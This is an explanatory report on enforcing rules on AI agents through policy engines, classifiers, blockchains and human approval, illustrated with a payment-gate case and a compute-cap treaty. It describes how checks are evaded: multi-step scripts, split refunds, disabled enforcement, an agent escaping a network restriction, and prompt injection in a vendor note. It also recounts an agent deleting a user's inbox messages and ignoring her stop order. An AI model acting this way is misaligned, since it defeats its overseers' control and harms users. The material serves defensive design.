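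Prifti and colleagues attribute most of the overhead to writing records to disk. One log entry took 127 microseconds and one checkpoint took 672 microseconds, a total of only 0.8 milliseconds. Either the path makes dozens of these writes, or other work takes up much of the time.

Both figures leave out the time that language models take. Prifti and colleagues replaced every model call with a stand-in, including any made by the checks, to isolate the time enforcement adds. An agent's user would not notice 33.3 milliseconds added to a three-second model call, an increase of 1.1%. But if a check needs its own three-second model call to reach a verdict, it takes 90 times as long as the rest of the governed path.

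For Case A, the difference affects capacity more than waiting time. At 15.4 microseconds per decision, 200 payments a second would keep one checker busy 0.3% of the time. At 33.3 milliseconds, they would keep 6.7 checkers busy on average, so the company would need at least seven and some spare capacity. A payment gate would do different work from a gate for software projects, so the company would have to time its own.

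Vendors' speed figures mostly cover only the decision itself. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) gives a 99th-percentile latency below 0.1 milliseconds for its policy engine but does not state the hardware, the number of rules or the load. The engine is stateless, so it keeps nothing in memory between requests. This makes it easy to run many copies, but another component would have to supply the day's total for a supplier, and fetching it could take longer than the decision. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* cites application developers who typically see decisions in under one millisecond, but that figure does not cover the slowest decisions.

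AWS's documentation gives no latency figure for rules that depend on an agent's earlier steps, though the service measures the time each evaluation takes and reports it to the customer. InfoQ notes that evaluation time can depend on the length of the event log, so a test on a new session might underestimate the delay after hours of heavy use.

### Fixed rules and trained classifiers

A fixed rule compares defined quantities, such as an amount and a limit. A trained classifier is a model that has learned from examples to estimate whether something belongs to a category, such as fraudulent invoices. If nobody can define a rule's terms exactly, only a classifier or a person can apply it. Fixed rules can also use a classifier's results. AWS's gateway rules have been able to do this since June 2026, with classifiers that look for planted instructions, harmful content and sensitive data, according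 to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). For example, a rule might block any payment whose invoice scores above 0.8 for planted instructions.

Somebody has to choose that threshold. Raising it lets more violations through, and lowering it blocks more legitimate payments. If the classifier wrongly blocks even 0.1% of Case A's 17.28 million daily payments, it makes 17,280 false blocks a day. The same number of payments already need human approval, so sending every false block to a person would double the reviewers' work.

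Most of the payments the classifier blocks would also be legitimate. Suppose one payment in 100,000 is fraudulent, or about 173 a day. A classifier that catches 99% of them stops 171 and misses two. But it also blocks 17,280 legitimate payments, so only about 1% of the blocked payments are fraudulent. A reviewer who sees 99 harmless payments for each fraudulent one may start approving blocked payments by habit. Half of the blocks would be correct only if the false-block rate fell to about one in 100,000 legitimate payments.

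The company can reduce false blocks by using fixed rules to select which payments the classifier checks. If it sends only the 1% of payments that go to new suppliers or changed bank accounts, the same error rate produces about 173 false blocks a day. However, the company would then miss any fraud in the other 99% that the fixed rules did not catch. In practice, the results depend on the classifier's error rate on the company's own invoices, which a vendor cannot know in advance.

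Adding more classifiers helps less than one might expect. Prifti and colleagues use this formula for the probability that all *K* classifiers miss the same violation:

*P*(miss) = *p*ᴷ + *ρ*(*p* − *p*ᴷ)

Here *p* is the chance that one classifier misses a violation, and *ρ* measures how far the classifiers' mistakes coincide, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). If each of three classifiers misses 20% of violations and their mistakes are independent, all three miss 0.8%. If *ρ* is 0.5, all three miss 10.4%, and if *ρ* is 1, they miss 20%, the same as one classifier. Prifti and colleagues argue that *ρ* cannot reach zero in practice because models share training data and have similar designs.

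Their simulations also show that a stricter voting rule lets through fewer bad tasks but refuses more good ones. With three judges that were each right only half the time, requiring unanimous approval let through 1.6% of bad tasks and refused 87.6% of good ones. Requiring only one approval let through 10.5% of bad tasks and refused 52.5% of good ones. The judges in a real system should be much better than this, but its owner faces the same trade-off. In their design, any judge can also issue a blocking verdict that the others can't outvote, so one judge that always blocks stops all work.

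### How software checks fail

The easiest way past a software check is often a route that the check does not cover. An agent that writes and runs a script may perform a dozen actions that the engine counts as one step. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* suggests running such code in a sandbox that submits each system call to the engine. Gaps can also appear where systems meet. AWS's rules about earlier steps do not cover requests that cross from one customer account or geographical region to another. They also do not apply if a request passes through a customer-run component that does not forward an identifying token. In September 2026, Press Trust of India reported that a network restriction had failed to keep an agent in an OpenAI training run from reaching an outside service.

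A rule can also fail when it names one action and a different action has the same effect. Tallam describes a customer-support agent that needs approval for refunds above a threshold but could achieve the same result with a series of smaller credits. Tallam proposes attaching the approval requirement to the power to give away money, whichever tool the agent uses. This closes the gap, but every small credit then needs a person's approval. A running total per customer would require far fewer approvals, provided it covers all tools and sessions.

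Rules can also be wrong from the start. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains an example, apparently by accident. The stated requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the code permits only amounts below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The engine would apply this rule as written and report no fault. AWS offers automated checks that flag rules that are too permissive or too strict, or that contain conditions nothing can satisfy, but somebody still has to compare the code with what the company meant.

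The program that evaluates the rules can also have errors. Prifti and colleagues found that their engine had been counting warnings as approvals, which made four different voting rules behave identically. They noticed only because their simulation didn't show the differences their theory predicted. A company without such a prediction might have run the faulty engine for a long time. Outdated data, such as an old supplier list, has a similar effect.

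Administrators can switch the gate off. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* describes a setting that makes the engine in AWS's service evaluate and record every action without enforcing its decisions. The setting is meant for testing, and a company would struggle to introduce new rules safely without it. But a dishonest administrator could also turn it on for the few seconds that a forbidden payment takes. The company can require two people to approve such changes and send an alert whenever one occurs, but these precautions are also software settings that somebody administers. The administrator may also be able to delete log entries, a risk that Tallam tested separately.

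A gate designed to fail closed may still fail open if managers order someone to bypass it. If the engine is down for an hour in Case A, no supplier gets paid, so managers have a strong reason to give that order, and the bypass may happen when nobody is watching closely. Failing closed is therefore credible only if the company also has spare engines that take over quickly.

### Repairing rules and isolating the engine

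Despite these weaknesses, software checks can be repaired quickly. An administrator can correct a threshold or remove a supplier without changing the agents or replacing any equipment. The company can also test a correction before enforcing it. AWS allows a new rule to run beside the active ones in log-only mode, where it evaluates real requests but blocks nothing. If the rule would have blocked 20,000 payments on its first day, the company finds out before any payments are stopped.

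Rules with memory are harder to replace while agents are working. When a customer adds or changes such a rule in AWS's service, the service ends all open sessions that use these rules, because the recorded history no longer matches the new rules. The next request in each session fails, and the agent has to start again with an empty history. Suppose a company relied on session history to cap payments to a supplier at €50,000, and the supplier had already received €45,000. After the change, the count would restart at zero, and the supplier could receive another €50,000. This is another reason to keep important totals outside the session.

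A company can also make the engine harder to attack by isolating it from the agent. Microsoft (2026) describes a configuration in which its toolkit's rule checks, tool restrictions and log run in the same process as the agent. Code in one process shares memory, so harmful code that the agent runs there might alter or bypass the checks. If the checks run in a gateway on another machine, the agent can send it requests but cannot access its memory, and the company can update the gateway without the agent's cooperation.

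Isolation adds delay, because each request has to cross a network, and it limits what the engine can observe. Tallam identifies seven points at which an engine could intervene, from planning to logging. Every system exposes the tool call, but few expose the agent's plan. A gateway that receives only tool calls can detect a bad plan only when the agent tries to carry out a step of it. Checks that run beside the agent can examine more of its work, and Microsoft has since published a specification of when in an agent's loop such checks should run and what information they should receive. A company can use both, with checks beside the agent for early warning and a separate gateway for the binding decision on payments.

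If the engine runs on a separate machine, the agent cannot reach it, but the people who run the machine still can. In Case A, this is mostly acceptable to the company, because it wants its own rules to hold and can divide the administrators' powers so that no one person can change the rules alone. In Case B, the data centre's administrators work for the state that the cap is supposed to bind. That state could order them to change the program that counts operations, and the other states could not tell from a copy of the original source code which program was actually running.

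## Blockchains: rules executed by many computers

If one operator on a blockchain alters the program, only that operator's computer produces different results. Anyone can run one of these computers on a public chain such as Ethereum, while a known group of organisations runs them on a permissioned ledger.

### One payment through a smart contract

Suppose the company in Case A holds the money for its suppliers as tokens, which are entries on Ethereum that only a smart contract can move. The contract stores the supplier list and each supplier's total for the day, and applies the same rule a policy engine would. When the purchasing agent proposes to pay €8,000, its harness writes a transaction and signs it with the agent's private key. The transaction is a message that names the contract, the supplier and the amount.

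The harness sends the transaction to one of Ethereum's computers, which passes it to the others. They hold it in their pools of pending transactions. For each 12-second slot, the protocol picks a validator, a participant who has deposited at least 32 ether (Ethereum's currency) as security against cheating. According to Ethereum's documentation page *Block proposal*, this validator takes transactions from its pool, runs them and publishes the result as a signed block. The other validators then run the same transactions. If a dishonest validator had recorded a payment that the contract forbids, the others would get a different result and reject the block.

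The transactions in a block run in order, each starting from the balances left by the one before. Two payments therefore cannot both rely on the same remaining €5,000 of a supplier's daily cap, as they could if two separate gates checked them. The drawback is that every payment has to join a single sequence.

If the contract rejects a payment, it undoes the transfer, but the company still pays a fee. In an example on the page *Blocks*, the fee is 0.005 ether if a contract accepts a transfer and 0.0035 ether if it rejects it. Both accepted and rejected transactions stay in the block, where anyone can read them, and a company may not want competitors to see what it pays its suppliers.

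### Inclusion and finality

A transaction that arrives at a random moment waits six seconds on average for the next slot, if the block has room. Its inclusion in a block is not yet permanent. If validators receive two conflicting blocks for one slot, they follow the one with more staked ether behind it, and the other block and its transactions drop out of the chain.

Finality takes much longer. Ethereum groups 32 slots into an epoch of 6.4 minutes, and validators vote on the first block of each epoch, called a checkpoint. According to *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a vote succeeds when it represents at least two-thirds of all staked ether. The Ethereum Foundation puts the expected time to finality at 16 minutes, made up of two epochs of voting and an average wait of half an epoch. Ethereum's developers would like to finalise each block within its own slot, which they call *single slot finality*,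 but the chain does not yet do this.

Edgington explains that waiting for finality protects validators against conflicting histories. If attackers hold less than a third of the stake, only one finalised history can exist. If they hold more, they may be able to finalise two, but they would lose at least a third of all staked ether, almost 13 million ether when Edgington wrote. Above that threshold the protection is financial, so it deters only attackers who care about losing the money.

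Which of the two times counts as decision latency depends on whether dropping the block also undoes the effect. If the payment is made in tokens, dropping the block cancels both the approval and the payment. If a bank sends ordinary euros once it sees the approval on the chain, dropping the block will not bring them back, so the bank should wait for finality. In Case A, about 192,000 payments would then be waiting at any moment. But few suppliers would mind a 16-minute delay, so speed is not the main obstacle for the company.

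### Capacity and fees

Ethereum measures the work in a transaction in units called gas. *Blocks* gives a target of 30 million gas per block and a limit of 60 million. If one payment, with its checks, used 50,000 gas (an invented figure), a block at the target would hold 600 payments, or 50 a second, and a block at the limit would hold twice as many. Case A's 200 payments a second would need 120 million gas per block, double the limit, even if nobody else used Ethereum.

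Adding validators doesn't increase capacity, because each of them runs every transaction. The limit exists so that ordinary participants can finish that work before the next slot. The next major upgrade, Glamsterdam, should let computers process transactions in parallel. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reported on 27 November that developers had set a date for the upgrade on a test network but not on the main one. The upgrade will also sharply raise the gas cost of storing new data, so a contract that stores an entry for each payment could become more expensive to use.

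The fee is the gas used multiplied by a price that varies with demand. At one US cent per payment, Case A would cost $172,800 a day. The company would also find the fees hard to budget for, because the price depends on other users' activity.

A rollup is a chain that runs transactions on its own computers and publishes them to Ethereum in batches. Often a single computer, the sequencer, decides their order, so it can answer quickly. Optimism, which develops rollup software, labels blocks "unsafe", "safe" or "finalized". An unsafe block is roughly one that the sequencer has announced, a safe block has its data on Ethereum, and a finalized block depends on Ethereum data that is itself final. Relying on the quick answer therefore means trusting one operator, and anyone who needs more assurance still has to wait the roughly 16 minutes that Ethereum takes to reach finality.

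*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) discusses the risk that a sequencer fails or refuses someone's transactions. Users can often submit them directly to the rollup's contract on Ethereum instead, which is slower but does not need the sequencer's consent. The paper also measures the gas used by 100 small transactions on a test version of Base, a rollup, and estimates a cost of $2.30 for 1,000 of them. At that price, one transaction per payment would cost the company about $40,000 a day. Those transactions each stored only a hash and a reference to the previous transaction, so a contract that checks supplier lists and totals might well cost more. A rollup avoids Ethereum's limit on computation, but all its users share its capacity, so the company would have to test whether its contract could handle 200 payments a second.

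Hyperledger Fabric, a widely used permissioned ledger, takes a different route. *ZK-Rollup for Hyperledger Fabric* (2026) sets out the steps: designated members run the contract and endorse the result, an ordering service puts the transactions in sequence, and the members validate them and commit them to the ledger. Only then does the client get an answer. Members pay for their own machines rather than a fee per transaction, and nobody has to wait for rounds of voting by thousands of strangers. *Incentive Alignment for Electricity Data Assets in China* (2026) reports these measurements from a Fabric network:

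| Transactions submitted per second | Committed per second | Mean latency | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.05 | 489 ms | 937 ms |
| 25 | 24.96 | 255 ms | 433 ms |
| 50 | 49.73 | 166 ms | 270 ms |

Latency fell as the load rose because Fabric waits to fill a block, and a busier network fills it sooner. Latency can't keep falling forever, and the test stopped at 50 transactions a second, a quarter of Case A's 200. *Performance Modeling and Evaluation of Hyperledger Fabric* (Melo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2025) found that block size and arrival rate can cut throughput by 70% and raise latency by 1,500%, so extrapolating from the test to Case A's rate would be risky.

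Each transaction in the test also updated a different entry, which avoided a problem that Case A would meet every day. When the experimenters had many transactions update the same few entries, Fabric reported conflicts. Its members run the contract before the ordering service puts transactions in sequence, so two payments to one supplier can both start from a total of €30,000. Once Fabric commits one, the other is based on an outdated total and Fabric rejects it. The cap holds, but the company has to resubmit a legitimate payment, perhaps several times if the supplier is popular. Splitting the cap into ten allowances of €5,000 would reduce the conflicts, but an €8,000 payment would then have to draw on two allowances.

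### What a contract can hold back

Everything described so far works only if the supplier money exists as tokens, because a contract controls only what exists on its chain. It cannot stop an email, a bank transfer or a training run, since none of these has to go through the chain.

Most companies pay suppliers from ordinary bank accounts. For a smart contract to control those payments, the bank or a gateway in front of it would have to refuse any payment order that lacks an approval recorded on the blockchain. Enforcement then depends on that check. If an administrator can switch it off, an attacker can bribe the administrator and does not need to corrupt any of the thousands of validators.

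A contract may also need information from outside the chain. It cannot look up a web page or read a meter, because validators who run it at different moments might get different answers and fail to agree on the result. A person or device, called an oracle, has to put the facts on the chain in a signed message, and everyone who relies on the contract has to trust that oracle. This is the oracle problem. Curry's *Limitations of Trust and Legitimacy in Blockchain* quotes the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as saying that confidence in data on a chain is only as high as confidence in the processes that put it there.

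In Case A, the contract can check the amount and the recipient, since both are in the transaction, but not whether the goods arrived or whether the account on the supplier list belongs to the supplier. If a dishonest employee gets a relative's account onto the list, every validator will approve payments to it.

Using several reporters helps when each can observe the same fact independently. For example, a contract that takes the median of five reported exchange rates tolerates two false reports. Sometimes, though, only one party can observe the fact. In Case B, the natural source for the number of operations is the data centre that performed them, and five reports copied from its meter are no more reliable than one.

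### Proofs about computations off the chain

One kind of fact doesn't require trusting the person who reports it. Whoever ran a program may be able to prove whether it followed a rule.

A zero-knowledge proof is data that lets others check that a computation was correct without seeing its private inputs. Checking the proof can take much less work than repeating the computation, so a contract can check it and release money without any validator running the rule itself. *The Aegis Protocol* (Adapala and Alugubelly, 2025) proposes such proofs for AI agents. The policy writer translates a policy into arithmetic conditions, the agent produces a proof that its intended action meets them, and a verifier accepts or rejects the proof. In the paper's example, an agent's clearance and the classification of some data are both numbers from 1 to 4, and the clearance minus the classification must be at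 least zero. An agent with clearance 2 therefore cannot produce a valid proof for data of class 3. In Case A, the condition could be that the day's total, including the new payment, is at most €50,000. The proof would let the company keep the total off the public chain.

The median time of 2.79 seconds to generate a proof is an assumption rather than a measurement, because the simulation drew the times from a distribution chosen to have about that median. If the figure were right, Case A would keep 558 provers busy on average. The simulation recorded no successful attack in 20,000 attempts, but its attackers never changed their strategy, and it simulated the cryptography instead of running it.

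Proofs about AI models are much harder to produce than proofs about short rules. A proof that a classifier gave an invoice a fraud score below 0.8 has to cover all of the classifier's arithmetic, and a large language model performs billions of operations for every word. The time it takes to prove a comparison of two numbers is therefore not a useful estimate of the time it takes to prove a model's output.

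A proof can be valid even if the translated policy contains an error, such as a number that overflows its range and accidentally grants a permission. Adapala and Alugubelly acknowledge this risk. The oracle problem also remains, because the proof would show that the classifier scored this invoice but wouldn't establish that the invoice was genuine.

An optimistic scheme avoids proving every result. The operator posts a result, and the contract accepts it unless somebody shows within a challenge period that it is wrong. This requires at least one honest verifier who is watching, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note. The verifier also needs the data to repeat the computation. If the challenge period in Case A were seven days (an invented length), about 121 million payments would await confirmation at any time. The company could pay at once and accept challenges later, but the scheme would then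 detect bad payments without preventing them.

Another reason optimistic schemes fit Case B poorly is that a challenger who wanted to check a training run of 10²⁵ operations would need the developer's training data and enough chips to repeat the run. A state that won't let inspectors count its chips is unlikely to hand over that data.

### Trials with AI agents

Only some systems that connect AI agents to blockchains can block an action. *A Blockchain-Monitored Agentic AI Architecture for Trusted Perception–Reasoning–Action Pipelines* (Jan, Razzaqi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that can. Its agents used LangChain, a toolkit for building agents on language models, and handled stock orders, traffic signals and health alerts. Before an action ran, a contract on Hyperledger Fabric checked that the agent was on a list of authorised agents and that the action's parameters were within safe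 bounds. A connector carried out only the approved actions.

Over 50 trials, a full decision took 1.82 seconds on average with the blockchain and 1.42 seconds without it. Of the 1.82 seconds, the blockchain check took 350 to 450 milliseconds and the agents' reasoning took 900 to 1,200 milliseconds. Throughput fell from about 55 transactions a second to about 45, which is less than a quarter of what Case A needs. Requests began to queue when the system had more than 50 agents.

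The contracts blocked 14 unsafe actions that the system without a blockchain carried out. That system had no gate, so the comparison doesn't show that the blockchain itself made the difference, although Jan and colleagues credit it. An ordinary policy engine can also check a list and a range, and would presumably have blocked the same 14 actions in much less time. Prifti and colleagues' whole governed path, including its log, added 33.3 milliseconds.

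A blockchain should add resistance to a dishonest operator, but the trial did not test this. The network had three member computers and a single ordering service, with no sign that rival organisations ran them. The traffic, health and stock systems were simulations. In a real deployment, an administrator with direct access to those systems could bypass the contract.

*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes a larger Fabric network with five ordering computers, on which agents sign a record of everything they do. Its main test measured how well the system detected malicious behaviour in six kinds of attack. The system did 15.0% and 16.6% better than two existing monitors on a score that combines missed attacks with false alarms. The improvement presumably came more from analysing the records than from storing them on a ledger.

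Other designs leave the blocking to software off the chain. *ERC-8004*, a standard for AI agents on Ethereum-type chains, provides three registries, which record agents' identities, clients' feedback and independent checks of agents' work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the feedback and checks arrive after the agent has acted. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) proposes a platform in which all the agents' outside actions go through a gateway. The platform can also copy agents' registrations to a public chain, but the gateway doesn't need the chain to block actions.

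*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes SIGIL, a system for vetting agents' "skills" that makes the division especially clear. A skill is a package of instructions and code that an agent loads to perform a task, and a malicious one can take control of the agent. At least five auditors examine each skill before it enters a registry. They deposit tokens and vote, with more weight given to those with better records, and a skill needs, for example, 60% of the weight to pass. When an agent later requests the skill, a program called the loader compares its hash and permissions with those in the registry and refuses any altered version. The loader blocked all 250 altered skills in a test.

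Shen and colleagues ran the registry on two blockchains, Solana and an Ethereum test network, and on two systems that are not blockchains, a tamper-evident database and a transparency log. The mean time to fetch and verify a skill ranged from 51.7 milliseconds with the database to 157.6 milliseconds with Solana. These times are for reading an existing record, which requires no new agreement among validators. Adding or withdrawing a skill would take longer on a blockchain. For detecting altered files, the database did the same job faster. Shen and colleagues say they need a blockchain only for the auditors' deposits, votes and rewards, so that no central administrator controls them.

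In an audit test on 1,079 real skills, 779 of them malicious, a committee of six automated methods classified 97.6% correctly, compared with 96.0% for the best single method. The committee missed 1.5% of the malicious skills and rejected 4.5% of the harmless ones. Each method had an equal vote, so the test did not measure how accurate paid auditors with unequal votes would be. Scanners helped choose and label the skills, which may have inflated the scores of methods that resemble those scanners.

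Shen and colleagues argue that honest auditing is an auditor's best strategy because voting against the consensus costs twice the basic reward. Their proof assumes that a bribe will be smaller than this penalty, but someone who expects to steal €50,000 with a malicious skill could afford a much larger one. The design also assumes that nobody can replace the loader, which belongs to the AI company. That assumption is reasonable when the threat is a malicious skill author, but the design gives no protection against the company itself.

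### When the code or its keepers fail

The best-known failure of a smart contract happened in 2016. The DAO was an investment fund on Ethereum whose investors would vote on what to finance. Its terms said that its code set the rules, not any legal text. Curry recounts that someone exploited a flaw in that code and took 3.6 million ether, then worth $50 million. Running the contract on many computers did not prevent this, because they all ran the faulty code correctly and agreed on the result.

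A waiting period in the contract kept the money from leaving immediately. During that time, the Ethereum community voted to undo the theft with a hard fork, a software change that splits a chain from its old version. Those who objected kept running the original chain, now called Ethereum Classic. A person claiming to be the attacker argued that the contract had permitted the withdrawal and that the fork was itself a seizure of property.

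The fork showed that people can overrule the code if enough of them agree to run different software. Ethereum's present finality rule did not exist yet, but it would not have prevented the fork, because it binds only those who keep using the software that contains it. Whether this is a weakness depends on who needs protection. The investors got their money back, but anyone who had relied on the record being permanent learned that it could be changed. The company in Case A could not count on a similar rescue, because millions of strangers have no reason to split a chain over one misdirected payment.

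Correcting a contract can also take too long. Curry describes a mistake in a routine upgrade at Compound, a lending service run by smart contracts, that exposed up to $162 million to anyone who noticed it. The developers found the mistake early, but Compound's rules required a vote lasting several days before anyone could change the code, and the losses continued during the vote. In Case A, a fault that lasted three days would affect nearly 52 million payments. An administrator's key that could replace the contract immediately would shorten the delay, but one person would again hold the power that the blockchain was meant to remove.

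The delay protected investors in The DAO and harmed users of Compound, so neither a fast nor a slow procedure is always right. A sensible compromise is to let one trusted person pause payments immediately but require a vote to resume them or change the rules. Someone who stole the pause key could then stop the company's payments but not redirect them.

Voting protects a contract only if no small group controls the votes. In ten popular organisations of this kind that the analysis firm Chainalysis studied in 2022, less than 1% of the participants held 90% of the voting rights. At Compound, ten holders had 57.86% of the votes. Curry also describes a struggle over Steem, a blockchain for blogging. The company behind the blogging site joined with another blockchain firm, Tron, and the community changed the software to remove Tron's voting power. The two companies then forked the chain to restore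 that power and kept control.

Capturing a permissioned ledger may take only an instruction to the people who run its computers. If the company in Case A owns every member computer, its administrators can change them all, so the ledger offers no more protection than an ordinary database and is slower. A thief who has an agent's signing key doesn't need to capture the ledger, because the contract will treat the thief's requests as the agent's.

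Congestion is another danger on a public chain. When other people's transactions fill the blocks, the company has to pay more or wait. The contract fails closed, since no money moves until a transaction is in a block. But corrections have to wait too, so if the company tries to remove a fraudulent supplier while the network is busy, a payment to that supplier may get into a block first. The participants who assemble blocks can also leave valid transactions out. According to The Block, Ethereum's developers have planned a change that would make this harder, but in late November 2026 they were debating whether to drop it in favour of work on protection against quantum computers.

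### Parties that share no operator

These drawbacks are worth accepting when several parties need a common rule and none will let another run it. Bindschaedler and colleagues take a similar view of records of agents' actions. They consider a log on storage that nobody can overwrite sufficient for a company's internal audits. Two firms that already agree on an auditor can use that auditor's service. A public chain becomes worthwhile when the parties have not agreed in advance on anyone neutral.

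By that standard, the payments in Case A hardly need a blockchain, because the company owns the money and wants its own rule to hold. A blockchain would be more useful if a supplier feared that the company would refuse to pay after delivery. A contract could hold the money from the start and release it when an agreed inspector confirms the delivery. Neither side could withdraw the money alone, though both would still depend on the inspector.

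Case B is a better fit in theory. No state would want a rival's server to control how much computation it has left, so each could run one of the computers that maintain a shared ledger. If China took part, the ledger would have to be permissioned, since China does not allow public blockchains, according to Curry. A contract would record each state's allowance and authorise the next portion of a training run only if, say, four of five states had signed. No state could raise its own allowance or change the rule alone.

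The ledger would need a method of agreement designed to tolerate dishonest members. The five-computer Fabric network for AI agents used Raft, which tolerates crashed machines but not machines that send false messages. The usual methods that tolerate dishonest members can handle only one among five, so two states acting together might block or corrupt the ledger.

The blockchain's delay would matter little. Ethereum takes 16 minutes to reach finality, and in that time ten thousand chips would perform about 9.6 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly 0.1% of the cap. The difficulty is that the data centre needs a trustworthy device to count the operations and stop the chips when no authorisation arrives. Without one, the contract could still hold a deposit from each state and confiscate it after a proven violation. This would punish violations without blocking them, and a state that badly wanted a larger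 model might accept losing the deposit.

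## Human review: a person approves or rejects

Unlike a fixed rule or a smart contract, a human reviewer can refuse a payment for a reason nobody anticipated. Many agent products rely on human review for their riskiest actions. Whether it works depends on how much attention the reviewer gives each request, which several experiments measured in 2026.

### One payment through an approval

Suppose the purchasing agent in Case A proposes to pay a supplier €30,000, above the limit for automatic payments. The policy engine returns ASK, and the gate holds the payment. The company could add other triggers, such as a new supplier, a changed bank account or a high fraud score. The company should not let the agent decide when a payment needs approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) warns that an agent's claim about where a request came from is not a reliable reason to skip approval.

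If the agent writes the payment description that a reviewer sees, the description may not match the actual payment. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that avoids this by taking the recipient and other details from a recorder that the agent cannot alter. The approval applies only to those exact details, so it is no longer valid if the agent later changes the account number.

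A reviewer can take seconds or minutes to decide, and the payment may first have to wait until a reviewer is free. Other payments to the same supplier may go through in the meantime, so the gate should check the daily cap again just before it releases the money.

If no reviewer answers, the gate can block the payment (fail closed), allow it (fail open) or pass it to another reviewer. If it fails open, an absent reviewer has the same effect as one who approves everything, so failing open makes sense only for actions the company can easily undo. If it fails closed and invoices lapse every weekend, managers may loosen the rule.

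### Actions, plans and interruption

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for at least three arrangements. In the one just described, a person approves each escalated action. In another, a person approves the agent's plan before the agent starts. In a third, a person watches the agent work and interrupts it when something goes wrong.

Approving plans rather than single actions requires far fewer decisions, and people appear to consider them more carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of requests to perform a single action. Part of the gap may exist because users also reject safe plans that aren't what they wanted. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch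 an error in the details of one step. For example, a user who approves the plan "Pay the March invoices" would not see that one account number is wrong.

With interruption, the agent acts without waiting for approval unless somebody stops it. Yan (2026) recounts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A stop button is more dependable if it cuts off the agent's credentials, because it then works whether or not the agent follows instructions.

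Even a working button may be too slow for Case A. A supervisor who needs 15 seconds to notice a fault and react lets through 3,000 payments. In Case B, a person could easily be fast enough, but would probably work for the state that wants the training run to continue.

### How many reviewers Case A needs

So far, one payment in a thousand has needed a person's approval. Suppose the company adds the other triggers, and 1% of payments, or two a second, now go to reviewers. If each review takes 60 seconds, the load formula gives 2 × 60 = 120 reviewers busy at every moment. Covering the whole week with people who work 40 hours takes 504 employees, not counting breaks and holidays. At €30 an hour, the reviews cost €86,400 a day. Reviewing all 200 payments a second would keep 12,000 people busy.

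The company also needs some spare capacity. The table applies the standard queueing model to this load. For comparison, the last column gives the wait if all payments of a special kind had to go to a single, equally busy expert.

| Reviewers on duty | Share of time busy | Mean wait before review | Mean wait for a single expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 92% | 1.6 seconds | 12 minutes |
| 125 | 96% | 6.6 seconds | 24 minutes |
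| 122 | 98% | 24 seconds | 1 hour |
| 121 | 99% | 54 seconds | 2 hours |
| 120 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

A large team of reviewers can work near full capacity with short waits, because one of them usually becomes free within a second. Waits grow long when a single expert works that close to capacity, so a company that sends all its unusual payments to one lawyer should expect long delays.

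The large team has little spare capacity for a surge, though. If the number of escalated payments rises by 10%, 125 reviewers fall behind by 420 payments an hour. They can keep up if they cut each review from 60 seconds to just under 57, and under pressure they probably will. Waiting times would then look normal while decisions got worse. Reid and colleagues warn that groups of agents may overload oversight faster than people can intervene.

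### How often reviewers catch a bad action

Hossain and colleagues tested a kind of error that is easy to miss. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so a reviewer can recognise the violation only by comparing the file's contents with the user's original restriction.

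Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
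| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last display may also be better than the log, but the experiment was too small to establish this. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with each display.

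Refusing legitimate requests would be a serious problem in Case A. Suppose the day's 173 fraudulent payments from the earlier example are all among the 172,800 that the gate escalates. At the rates in the table, reviewers with the short description would stop about 78 frauds and refuse about 14,400 legitimate payments. With the best display, they would stop about 131 and refuse about 24,500. Real reviewers would probably refuse fewer legitimate payments and miss more frauds. Half of the requests behind the table's rates were unsafe, so those reviewers had more reason to be suspicious.

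In Yan's experiment, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of everyday tasks involving 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these excessive actions and spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and passed the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participants, who blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions.

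Some approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that reviewed every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some participants may have thought the call was helpful even though nobody had requested it.

Anthropic's experiment came closer to routine work. The company hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, a trained classifier that blocks dangerous actions, stopped 89% of the same commands.

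Anthropic ran this study to support a change to its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. The 89% is also harder to interpret without a rate of false blocks from the same test. Still, these weaknesses don't easily explain such a large gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

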